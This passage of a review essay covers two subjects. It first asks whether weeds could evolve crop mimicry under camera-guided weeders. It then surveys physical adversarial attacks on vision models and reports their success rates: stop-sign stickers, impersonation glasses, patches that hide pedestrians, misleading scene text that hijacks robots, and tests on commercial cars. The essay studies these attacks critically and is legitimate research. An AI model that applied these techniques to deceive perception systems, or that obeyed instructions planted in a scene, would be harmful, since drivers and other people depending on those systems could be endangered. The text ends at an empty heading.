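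Inside a crop, the machine has to tell plants apart, and a mimic's chance of surviving depends on how large an area the machine then treats. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sprayers that treat a whole patch, a band along the row, a small spot or a single plant. A wheat-like ryegrass plant in a sprayed patch dies along with its neighbours, however the classifier labelled it. It benefits from its appearance only if the machine targets individual plants or small spots.

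Mechanical weeders differ in a similar way. They can cut everything between the rows without identifying plants, but within a row they have to go around each crop plant, so they spare any weed they misclassify as one. *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* describes the Kult-iSelect hoe, which uses the same set of hydraulic blades in both places. A weed in its path therefore survives only if it looks like the crop and grows in line with it.

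Lasers are the most selective weeding tools. University of Wisconsin Extension's *robotics and automation for weed management* describes a first-generation laser weeder from the Seattle company Carbon Robotics, which is 20 feet wide and has 42 cameras and 30 lasers. Its software distinguishes crops from weeds, identifies the weed species and locates the growing point for the laser to hit. Thierry Besançon, a weed scientist at Rutgers University, tested a demonstration unit on spinach, peas and beet in 2024. According to Rutgers University's *Blast Them*, it killed weeds half a centimetre from crop seedlings without harming the crop and controlled weeds as well as herbicides did.

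The programmers' choice of what to recognise also affects which weeds survive. A machine that fires only at plants it recognises as weeds will spare any weed that looks unfamiliar, whether or not it resembles the crop. Washington State University's *herbicide weed resistance robotics and artificial intelligence in agriculture* (2021) instead proposes a robot that recognises only the crop and destroys every other plant. Such a robot wouldn't need pictures of every weed species in every kind of weather. It would also make resembling the crop the main way for a weed to escape by its looks.

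Camera-guided weeding is growing from a small base. Vision Systems Design's *Precision Agriculture* says it is not yet common, and cites a January 2024 US government report that only 27% of US farms used any precision technology, including tools for measuring yields. John Deere's See & Spray machines treated more than a million acres (about 400,000 hectares) in 2024, according to a company director quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Beyond herbicides* (2025). Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) summarises field trials in Kansas and Illinois in which such sprayers used significantly less herbicide than conventional ones, so farmers have a financial reason to adopt them. Laser weeders are still a niche product, and prices start at around $500,000.

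Most of this work takes place in corn, soybeans and vegetables, where many of the weeds look nothing like the crop. The grass weeds of cereals already look much more like the crop. Seed World's *AI Cameras Take on One of UK Farming’s Toughest Weeds* reports that Rothamsted Research, Bosch and other partners have built a sprayer with cameras that can find black-grass at several stages of growth.

### The argument for mimicry under cameras

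Coleman and colleagues applied the old idea of crop mimicry to these machines in a paper from 2023. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Weeds of one species differ in appearance, and they inherit part of the difference.
2. The classifier makes more mistakes on the weeds that look more like the crop.
3. The weeds it mistakes for crop survive and set seed.
4. This happens again every season, over large areas.

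If all four hold, resemblance to the crop should increase, as it did in barnyardgrass.

The safest premise is that some of the variation among weeds is inherited. Ryegrass is highly variable, although some of its variation comes from the soil, the weather and the plants around it. A weed that looks like wheat only because it grew in the shade will not pass on the resemblance.

The evidence for the second premise mostly compares species. In Coleman's thesis, detectors significantly confused classes that look alike. *Multispectral Fine-Grained Classification of Blackgrass in Wheat and Barley Crops* (2024) presents more than 15,000 images from 51 British fields and describes black-grass as hard to classify because it looks so much like the cereals around it. But selection acts on differences within a species. If a network misses black-grass mainly when leaves cover it or the picture is blurred,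 the survivors will look no more like wheat than the dead plants did. For the premise to hold, the network must miss the most wheat-like tenth of a ryegrass population more often than the least wheat-like tenth. A manufacturer could check this with the pictures it already has.

A misclassified plant may still die if the farmer also sprays the whole field or if someone weeds it by hand afterwards. Scott Stoddard, a farm adviser in California, says in Growing Produce's *Laser Weed Control in the Farm Field* that lasers reduce the time spent on hand weeding but don't eliminate it. Where people follow the machine, a weed survives only if both miss it. Coleman warns about using one program to guide both the precision tillage and the sprayer. The farmer then appears to be using two methods of control, but a single mistake protects the plant from both.

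A rare variant is more likely to be present, and so able to spread, over a larger area. Even at a low density of one weed per 10 square metres, 400,000 hectares hold about 400 million weeds. A mutation that occurs in one plant per million would be present in about 400 of them. In a group of villages weeding by hand, the same mutation might not have appeared for many years.

Stephen Duke, a veteran weed scientist at the University of Mississippi, wrote in an editorial on the Rutgers trials that no new technology had impressed him so much since glyphosate-resistant crops. The comparison also supports Coleman's fourth premise, because farmers adopted those crops on a vast scale and relied on glyphosate alone to weed them, and weeds that could survive it became one of the main problems in American agriculture.

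### Two generations of ryegrass

Coleman's thesis (2024) tested experimentally whether selection can make a weed resemble a crop, a question previously argued by analogy. Two generations of selection for wheat-like plants in annual ryegrass produced inherited changes that made the plants' form more like wheat's, with a heritability of 0.43.

The experiment tested the new claim only if a program chose the parents, since selection by a person would have repeated the history of barnyardgrass on a small scale. In the interview with GROW, early in the work, Coleman described greenhouse experiments that selected plants with an image-based algorithm trained to label each one as wheat or annual ryegrass. The team then crossed the selected ryegrass plants and tracked how the population's physical traits changed. A classifier therefore most likely chose the parents.

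Even so, selection can be easier in a greenhouse than in a field. A classifier gives each plant a score for wheat, and an experimenter can breed from the plants with the highest scores even if the classifier correctly labels all of them as ryegrass. A weeder in the field would kill all of those plants, because a plant there benefits only if its score crosses the threshold for wheat in at least some photographs.

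The thesis's abstract reports a change in the plants' form, which does not show that the classifier's error rate rose. Selected plants might grow more upright while the network still recognised them by leaf colour or texture. The best test would compare the offspring of selected plants with those of randomly chosen plants, grown side by side and photographed in the same way. If the classifier mistook the selected plants' offspring for wheat more often, the weeds would have begun to evade it. Testing a different network on the same pictures would then show whether the weeds had come to resemble wheat in general or had only developed traits that the first network misclassifies.

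The number of parents also matters, because a small group can differ from the rest of the population by chance. With a heritability of 0.43 and ten randomly chosen parents in each generation, the average typically drifts by about 0.3 standard deviations over two generations, compared with about 0.1 for 100 parents. A shift well beyond those amounts, or the same shift in several separate lines, would be hard to attribute to chance.

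### What the breeder's equation predicts

Plant breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S.

The selection differential S is the average trait value of the plants that breed minus that of the whole population. The response R is the average trait value of their offspring minus that same population average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the variation in the trait that parents pass on additively. If h² is zero, selection has no effect on the next generation, and if it is one, the offspring match their parents on average.

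Suppose that ryegrass shoots lean 40 degrees from the vertical on average, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and that a breeder uses plants averaging 30 degrees. S is then one standard deviation, about what breeding from the most upright 38% of plants would produce. With h² = 0.43, the offspring would average 35.7 degrees, a shift of 4.3 degrees or 0.43 standard deviations. If the heritability stayed the same, five such generations would shift the average by 2.15 standard deviations, making the average plant more upright than about 98% of the original plants.

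The formula also applies to the example weeder, which sprays any plant with a cue above 1, when ryegrass averages 2 and wheat averages 0. At first the machine spares 16% of the ryegrass. These survivors average about 1.5 standard deviations closer to wheat than the whole ryegrass population, so the next generation's average moves 0.43 × 1.53 = 0.66 closer to wheat, to 1.34. The machine then spares 37% of the ryegrass, and the same calculation gives the average for the following generation.

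| Generation of ryegrass | Share spared if h² = 0.43 | Share spared if h² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 37% | 24% |
| Third | 54% | 33% |
| Fourth | 66% | 41% |

The lower heritability is probably closer to field conditions. The thesis's figure is for the form of the plants, but a weeder responds to a photograph, where glare, wind and camera angle add variation that isn't inherited. If this added variation equals the variation among the plants themselves, the heritability of what the camera records falls to about 0.2. Heritability also tends to be lower in an uneven field than in a greenhouse, where every pot gets similar soil and water.

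Old seed and outside pollen also slow the response. Ryegrass leaves a large store of seed in the soil, so many of next year's seedlings come from plants that grew before the machine arrived. If half of them do, the first year's shift is half as large. Ryegrass also needs pollen from other plants, and if all of it comes from unweeded ryegrass along the fence, the shift halves again. Together these would reduce the first year's shift from 0.66 to about 0.16 standard deviations. The formula is reliable for only a few generations, because selection gradually uses up the variation it acts on.

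Other weeds have responded quickly to selection on other traits. In an Australian experiment, researchers sprayed susceptible ryegrass with the herbicide diclofop-methyl and bred from the survivors. By the third generation, more than 95% of plants survived the normal dose. That resistance behaved as a dominant trait, which can spread faster than a change in overall shape. Flowering time in wild radish is probably a closer comparison because it varies continuously. AHRI's *Early flowering wild radish paradox* describes an experiment in which the agronomist Michael Ashworth selected for early flowering over five generations. *Adaptations in wild radish (Raphanus raphanistrum) flowering time, Part 1* presents a simulation with adjustable heritability that accurately reproduced six generations of genetic change from greenhouse selection without any correction along the way. Such predictions can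 therefore work in a weed over roughly the period the table covers.

### Objections and replies

Law's main objection is that machines don't get tired, bored or hot, and so make fewer mistakes than people. The objection is stronger because weeds can also survive for reasons unrelated to their looks, such as a blocked nozzle or late emergence. Suppose that 5% of the plants the machine targets survive in this way. If the classifier also spares the most wheat-like 16%, the population shifts about 0.49 standard deviations toward resembling wheat in one generation. If the classifier spares only about one plant in 700, nearly all the survivors escaped by chance, and the population shifts by less than 0.04. An accurate machine could therefore delay mimicry for a long time.

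Tirelessness also has a drawback. A tired person misses weeds more or less at random, which doesn't favour any particular appearance, but a program tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of plant. Besançon's laser weeder needs several passes a season, because new weeds keep emerging and large ones take too long to kill. If each pass catches an ordinary weed 90% of the time and a partial mimic 50% of the time, the mimic is five times as likely to survive one pass. After three independent passes, 12.5% of the mimics remain but only 0.1% of the ordinary weeds, a 125-fold advantage. The extra passes kill more weeds of both kinds, but mimics make up a much larger share of the survivors.

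Law also points out that a machine can use infrared or other light that people can't see. A weed would then have to match the crop in more ways, which should take longer. Coleman and colleagues cite a 2003 test in tomatoes in which sensors that divide light into many narrow bands distinguished crop from weeds with more than 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for a system based on ordinary colour. But the readings for some weeds change with the season and with how densely they grow. The equipment is also expensive and needs a lot of computing power, and interest in it for commercial weeders declined as ordinary cameras became cheap. Selection can also act on a plant's reflectance, as it did in barnyardgrass, which changed the colour of its stems as well as its posture.

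Manufacturers could instead retrain the classifier on the new weeds, or breeders could make the crop easier to recognise. *Genetic colouring could unlock robotic weeding* (King, 2024) describes a proposal by plant geneticists in Copenhagen to do the latter. Both responses require somebody to notice the problem. With ryegrass, growers could notice it once the plant's distinguishing features appear, after several weeks of growth. A field full of unmistakable ryegrass that the machine passed over in spring would be a clear warning, but by then the plants are close to setting seed.

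Weeds may also have easier ways to escape than changing their appearance. Some wild radish in Australia seems to have escaped through timing. Farmers there collect or destroy weed seeds at harvest, and Ashworth told Shepparton News about a population that sheds its pods before the wheat harvest, apparently in response to 20 years of this treatment. Ryegrass under a camera-guided sprayer might likewise evolve resistance to the herbicide before it evolved a better disguise. Herbicide resistance doesn't protect weeds from lasers or blades, which is part of the appeal of these tools to growers whose herbicides no longer work. Where growers use them, weeds have more to gain from emerging late or looking like the crop.

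### The search for mimics in the field

No published report describes a weed population that has come to resemble its crop because of camera-guided weeding. AgForce, a farmers' organisation in Queensland, passed Coleman's warning to its members in 2024 and noted that some camera sprayers were already being used in crops, but it reported no such case.

It is too early to be reassured by this absence. Few cereal fields have had cameras for more than a few seasons, and a shift of 0.16 standard deviations a year would be too small to notice by casual observation. A grower who found surviving ryegrass would reasonably suspect the nozzles or the herbicide first. The US rice fields that Olsen describes are not reassuring either, because the machines that replaced hand weeding there did not select plants by their appearance.

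Fan's method would provide a better test. Researchers could collect ryegrass seed from fields with several years of camera-guided weeding and from similar fields without it, grow it all in one place, and run the version of the classifier used in the camera-weeded fields on photographs of the seedlings. Mimicry would appear as a higher error rate on seedlings from those fields, and growing the plants to maturity would confirm that they were ryegrass. Seed collected before a machine's first season would make the comparison much stronger, because researchers could see what the same population looked like before selection by the camera.

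## Laboratory experiments with manufactured attacks

Researchers who make a deceptive object can photograph it and an unaltered copy with the same camera on the same afternoon. With an evolved mimic, they would have to guess what it looked like before it evolved the resemblance. Laboratory attacks are therefore the clearest evidence that a particular appearance causes a particular error. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone could cause that error in a deployed system, because researchers' experimental choices raise or lower the success rate.

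### How researchers build and test an attack

Researchers usually begin with a threat model. They then design the attack using a classifier they already have, averaging over changes in angle, distance and light so that the attack works despite them. Finally, they make the object, film it, and compare how often it succeeds with the results for an unaltered control.

Most of the founding studies gave the attacker full knowledge of the network, known as white-box access. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, defend this choice by arguing that an attacker might reverse engineer a car's classifier and that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker. Both reasons are fair, but they make a white-box success rate more like an upper limit than a forecast of success in the field.

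The physical setting also limits the attacker, who can put stickers on a road sign but can't repaint the sky behind it. Very faint changes don't work either. In a 2016 study of face recognition, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled a network digitally by altering the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255, but printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps. A physical attack has to use patterns that people can see, so its changes are closer to the large ones available to a weed.

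Researchers often train a small classifier themselves for these experiments. The main network in the road-sign study recognised 17 American signs and labelled 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Sharif's team used networks that recognised 10, 143 or 2,622 people. Digital attacks that altered only a pair of glasses to make the wearer pass for a chosen person succeeded every time on the two smaller networks and 92% of the time on the largest. The team suspected that the labels of the many other people in the largest network interfered with the attack. If so, results from small networks overstate how well the attack would work on larger ones.

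*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging over views. The designer improves the attack's average score over many simulated views, which differ in rotation, distance, brightness and camera noise, rather than its score on one picture. The method does not guarantee success outside the simulated range, and researchers often test on much the same range they designed for. A high success rate in such tests shows that the attack works under the changes its designers expected, but it may still fail under others, such as a wet lens.

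Colours vary from one print to the next, so an attack may fail only because it printed badly. Printing only the best few of many designs biases results the other way, making attacks look more effective. Filming can also bias results. Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car and drove towards a sign at up to 20 miles per hour, but they cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they made the cropping partly random, one set of stickers had an average success rate of 70% on one network and 60% on another, lower than in any of the hand-cropped tests of the same design. Frames from a single drive also share the same road and light, so 30 frames provide much less evidence than 30 separate trials.

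The last choice is which photographs to count. Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph of the altered sign only if the network labels the unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This excludes photographs that the network would have misread without the attack. If the network reads the unaltered sign correctly at 90 of 100 positions and gives the altered sign the attacker's label at 72 of those 90, the success rate is 80%.

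### Glasses, stickers and a turtle

Sharif's study, *Accessorize to a Crime*, tested real glasses frames with a printed pattern stuck to the front. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression. Each tried to impersonate one randomly chosen person on each of two networks, giving six pairs of wearer and target. Two pairs succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. A working system would reject doubtful matches. With a suitable minimum score for each network, the first two pairs still succeeded every time. One of the 88% pairs, a 41-year-old man impersonating the actress Milla Jovovich, fell to 48%, and the other fell to 75%. The 16% pairs fell to zero.

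The control photographs showed the wearers without glasses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the printed pattern from the effect of wearing any glasses. This is a concern for the ten-person network, because only one person wore glasses in its training pictures. His printed frames failed to hide his identity until the team made them larger, and the researchers thought the network had come to associate glasses with him. A colleague then passed for him in 88% of her photographs, and plain frames might have produced part of that effect.

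*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that works beside almost any object, whereas the glasses were made for one face. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. For the main test, they pasted the patch digitally at random places in photographs, using 400 photographs for each patch size. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster in the same way, and it fooled the networks far less often than the patch did.

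Brown and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having to give one label to the whole picture. It therefore learns to name whatever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. They expected a detector to draw a box labelled "toaster" around the patch instead and treat the rest of the scene as usual. If so, such a patch would affect a weeder only where the patch lay, because a weeder looks at each plant separately.

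Misclassifying road signs can have more serious consequences. Attacks on them can also be compared fairly, because Eykholt and colleagues photographed several altered signs from the same 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. The unaltered signs got the right label every time. The last column of the table applies an extra condition to the published scores, requiring the network to give the attacker's label at least 50% confidence.

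| Alteration | Network trained on | Attacker's label | Photographs with that label | With a share of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a whole stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Stickers like graffiti on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
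| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Mostly German signs | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | American signs | Stop | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The faded arrow kept the network from recognizing the right-turn sign in any of the 15 photographs, but a system that ignored doubtful labels would hardly ever have mistaken it for a stop sign. The graffiti stickers failed mainly at close range, where a correct reading would come too late for a car to stop. They worked in one of the five photographs taken from 5 feet and in all seven taken from 15 feet or more.

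With only 15 photographs, success in every one would be compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, even if the photographs were independent. In the driving tests, the poster succeeded in every sampled frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of sampled frames on the American network and 87.5% on the other.

All of these networks received a picture that already contained little except the sign. A car has to find the sign first, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested that step with data shared by Eykholt's team. The detectors still recognised the stop signs, but Eykholt's team soon extended the method to detectors by covering the whole red area of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the dispute, instead puts a sticker with small dots on the camera lens. This leaves the signs untouched but requires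 physical access to the lens.

Athalye and colleagues wanted to go beyond flat signs and make an object that would deceive a classifier from every side, so they designed surface colours for a turtle and a baseball and had the objects 3D-printed. They photographed each one 100 times while walking round it and moving it. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in ten. The network labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

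These figures come from many views of only two objects, so they don't show how reliably the method produces such objects. The simulations are better evidence because they covered 200 combinations of an object and a wrong label, with 100 random views of each. The attacker's label came up in 83.4% of views on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across combinations, because some designs worked from nearly every angle and others did much worse.

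### Hiding from a detector

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a single patch, about 40 centimetres square, to hide anyone who holds it in front of their body. Unlike stop signs, which all have the same shape, people vary in build, clothes and posture. The target detector, YOLOv2, gives each box it predicts two kinds of score, one for whether the box contains any object and one for which class the object belongs to. The team designed patches to lower the first score, the second, or both, and compared them with a patch of random noise.

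| Patch pasted onto each person | People the detector still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Designed to lower the "person" score | 78% |
| Designed to lower both scores | 39% |
| Designed to lower the "any object" score | 26% |

The first row is 100% because the experiment treated the detector's output on the original pictures as the ground truth. The noise row is a better baseline, since any square of cardboard hides part of a person. The detector missed 13% of the people when the cardboard showed only noise. Compared with noise, the best patch reduced the number of people found by about 70%.

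The rows also show that hiding worked much better than mimicry. Patches that attacked the class score tended to push the detector towards a different label, and one early design came to look like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. Thys and colleagues also expected teddy-bear patches to transfer badly to detectors without a teddy-bear class.

These percentages all come from patches pasted in digitally. The team also printed a patch and filmed people carrying it. They report that it worked quite well when held in the right place, but they did not count successes. The patches transferred poorly to detectors of a very different design. Most later research has tried to remove these limits. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes the progression from the cardboard square to printed T-shirts, then to clothes with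 a repeating pattern that works from all sides, and finally to camouflage clothes that look fairly natural. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents patches that attack several stages of the detector at once, including the last one, which discards overlapping boxes. It reports high success rates against several detectors but says the patches could still look more natural.

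A thermal camera records heat, so the colours of a printed T-shirt have little effect on its image. An attacker has to control the temperature of what the camera sees, as an earlier attack on pedestrian detectors did with small light bulbs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) addresses the same problem with 3D modelling. This work has only limited bearing on Law's hope that infrared will help weeding machines, because the infrared light that separates crop from weed is mostly reflected sunlight, not heat. Still, the light-bulb attack shows that attackers can adapt when a defender switches to a new band of the spectrum.

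Cameras on drones and satellites look almost straight down, as a weeder's camera does, so an attacker has fewer viewing angles to allow for but may have very few pixels to work with. A patch one metre across covers about 50 pixels in each direction if each pixel spans two centimetres of ground, but only about three if each spans 30. Researchers have tried patches that resemble rust, and patterns placed in the background instead of on the vehicle or aircraft. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines how well patches work once they are made into physical objects, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricts its designs to colours measured from real inks.

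### Attacks made of recognisable features

Most of these patterns look like noise or odd modern art, and studying them reveals little about why they work. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) took inspiration from the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly. Anyone can describe an eyespot, and it works on different predators against different backgrounds. To get something similar, the researchers adjusted the inner workings of an image generator, a network that produces pictures, instead of individual pixels, so the results contained coherent shapes whatever they changed.

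The comparison with animals is apt in that a classifier, too, may be fooled by a partial likeness. Casper and colleagues mention the mimic octopus, which copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and show a photograph of one that a standard network labels as a sea snake. One photograph is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that a mimic can fool chicks by copying only a few features.

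The attacks also differ from mimicry in how they look to people. The team wanted patches that look to people like something other than the attacker's label, whereas an eyespot looks like an eye to us too. The clearest example began with patches designed to make a network classify bees as flies. These patches were full of coloured circles, so the researchers tried pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97%, although a traffic light doesn't look like a fly to people. The network had apparently learned to associate coloured balls with flies, but only when the picture also contains something bee-like.

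The researchers published the six pictures, out of 50, in which the pasted object raised the wrong label's score the most, so these examples don't show how reliably the attack works. For a test with printed patches, they made 100 designs, chose the ten that had done best digitally and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a pair of sunglasses. Across the 90 photographs, the attacker's label scored 31% on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. This average is not comparable to a success rate, because it could come from fooling the classifier completely in a third of the photographs or from affecting all of them slightly. The wide spread suggests something in between. The average is still far above the 0.2% that ordinary pictures of the attacker's class scored when the researchers pasted them in digitally as patches.

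Image generators have improved greatly since then, and attackers can now produce a picture from a written description. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes an earlier attempt to make a patch look innocent by disguising it as a QR code. *AngleRoCL* (2025) builds on the discovery that several detectors will still report a stop sign when a generator draws one without some of the features people rely on, such as its usual shape or lettering. The attacker needs no access to the detectors. This recalls the argument over whether networks use real patterns that people overlook. A generator trained on captioned photographs is not tailored to any particular detector, so if its pictures fool several of them, the cause is probably something they all learned about stop signs.

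*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes generated pictures that are meant to look harmless to people but make a detector report a road sign that isn't there. The average success rate with physical objects was 83.3%. The stop-sign version succeeded in 85.4% of trials in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, when it did worst at long range. Ma and colleagues tested their attacks on six detectors, with designs dating from 2015 to 2024.

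The 85.4% measures something different from the 84.8% that Eykholt's stickers achieved from a moving car. The 84.8% is the share of hand-cropped frames in which a real stop sign got one particular wrong label, while the 85.4% is how often a detector found a stop sign where none stood. The harm would also differ, since the first error would make a car fail to stop and the second would make it brake for nothing.

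Other teams use generators to make patches that hide objects. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys several of these methods, including one that lets the user choose the patch's style. One of the few practical obstacles to the older attacks was that a person nearby would wonder what the patch was for. A patch that passes for an ordinary print removes that obstacle.

### Misleading text in the scene

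Vision-language systems, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also read text in those pictures. An attacker can therefore mislead them with written words, without any optimisation. Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLIP would label an apple an iPod if somebody stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language systems by 26% on average in tests on SCAM, a later collection of such pictures. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten notes, so digital tests of this attack seem to be a good guide to physical ones. The same paper extends the problem to stickers on objects that a household robot has to pick up.

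A note on an apple fits the definition of an adversarial example, because a person reads the note and still sees an apple. It is less clear whether text that gives an instruction fits. *CHAI* (2025) uses text in the scene to hijack the commands of robots and other machines that act on visual input. Such a machine may perceive everything correctly, including the text, and err only by obeying it. Improving its vision would not prevent this error, and improving its ability to read might make the error more likely.

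The measure of success changes too. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) looks for text that makes a robot spend too long reasoning. The robot could reach the right answer too late to act on it, and a test that checked only its answers would miss the attack. SceneTAP, an attack that *Not What You Asked For* describes, still aims to cause wrong answers. It writes misleading text that looks natural in its surroundings and places the text where it is most likely to deceive the system.

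Written text, like a printed patch, must still fool the classifier when photographed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how attacks of this kind respond to changes in font size, rotation, blur, noise and contrast. But letters are designed to be legible from many angles and in poor light, so text already has much of the robustness that Athalye's method has to compute. Natural selection can't produce this kind of attack because weeds can't grow written words.

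### How reliably the best general systems see

A system misreads pictures partly because of attacks and partly because it makes errors even without them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of this ordinary error rate for the strongest general systems. The Google team wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 79 of them about images. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs without steam or following a drawn arrow. At least three out of four people had to solve the first question in each group, and an earlier system had to have failed each question at least once. The team then asked 18 systems each question six times.

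The five best systems answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of the four questions in a group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this on 92.4% of groups. It scored 90.2% on the groups that test vision most directly, through colours, counting, reading, arrows and charts, while the other eight leading systems scored 62.4% to 81.7%.

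Across all 18 systems, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. In 16% of the cases where a system failed a question, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, as seedlings in a crop normally are. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

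These scores probably understate how well the systems do on everyday pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already caused a failure. People's single answers to the first question in each group were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best systems' answers. The study didn't ask anyone the same question 16 times, so it has no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

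Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematical and rule-following tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose only from 67% to 70% for vision, compared with 55% to 98% for the other tasks. Thinking longer about a picture seems to add little to what a system initially took from it.

The best system, GPT-6.2 Astra, also nearly always got the same questions wrong. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% in all four. An attacker can therefore use trial and error to find a picture that the system gets wrong, then use it again.

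Different companies' systems also often failed on the same picture. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 systems failed on the same version, a picture nobody had designed to transfer from one system to another. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced 11 failures.

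## Tests on commercial systems

Makers of commercial cars keep their networks secret, so an attack usually has to transfer from a public network. Mistakes that several companies' systems share therefore help attackers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) counted six earlier studies that had hidden or faked road signs with physical patches or posters. Only two of those studies had tested a commercial car, with one car each, while Wang's team tested four.

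### Four cars and 30 combinations

The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers told the makers about their results and agreed not to reveal which four they had tested, so owners can't tell whether their model was fooled. Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognises both, which makes five functions to attack.

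All the attacks aimed to hide a sign. Wang's team chose three published designs that had already transferred between networks: one from Eykholt's group, one from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and one from Jia and colleagues (2022). Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, two of the copies did about as well as the originals and the Zhao copy did better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain failures on the cars. The team built each design on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, making six versions. With five functions to attack, there were 30 combinations.

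Each trial was one drive towards a sign on the roof of a parking structure, on a sunny afternoon, starting about 50 metres away. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign before the car passed it. Speed limits appear on these displays only as the car passes the sign, so the researchers checked for them at that moment. They repeated every combination three times. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

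| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign in all three runs | Attacks that hid it in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 | 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 | 4 |
| Car 2 | Speed limit | 0 | 6 |
| Car 3 | Speed limit | 0 | 6 |
| Car 4 | Speed limit | 0 | 6 |

The two successes were the Eykholt attack built on Faster R-CNN and the Zhao attack built on YOLOv5. Each failed against the same stop-sign function when the team built it on the other detector. The Jia attack had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study but fooled none of these cars. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 approaches, or about 7%, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The reported rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work. The Eykholt attack had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, but was one of the two that succeeded, while the Jia attack had the highest, at 89.8%.

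With only three runs of each test, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and three failures with one as high as about 70%. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would have given the same results, because every approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They also point out that 30 runs of each test would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. The 84 failures in the other 28 combinations are better evidence, since together they make it unlikely that these attacks often work on these functions.

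The cars drove at 5 miles per hour, the limit on the roof. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. The cars therefore had far more time to find a hidden sign than they would on most roads, so the results may understate how effective the attacks could be there.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all five listed brands and assumes that all of a brand's cars use the same system. If Toyota is the brand they left out, the other four account for about 19%.

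### Cars that remember signs

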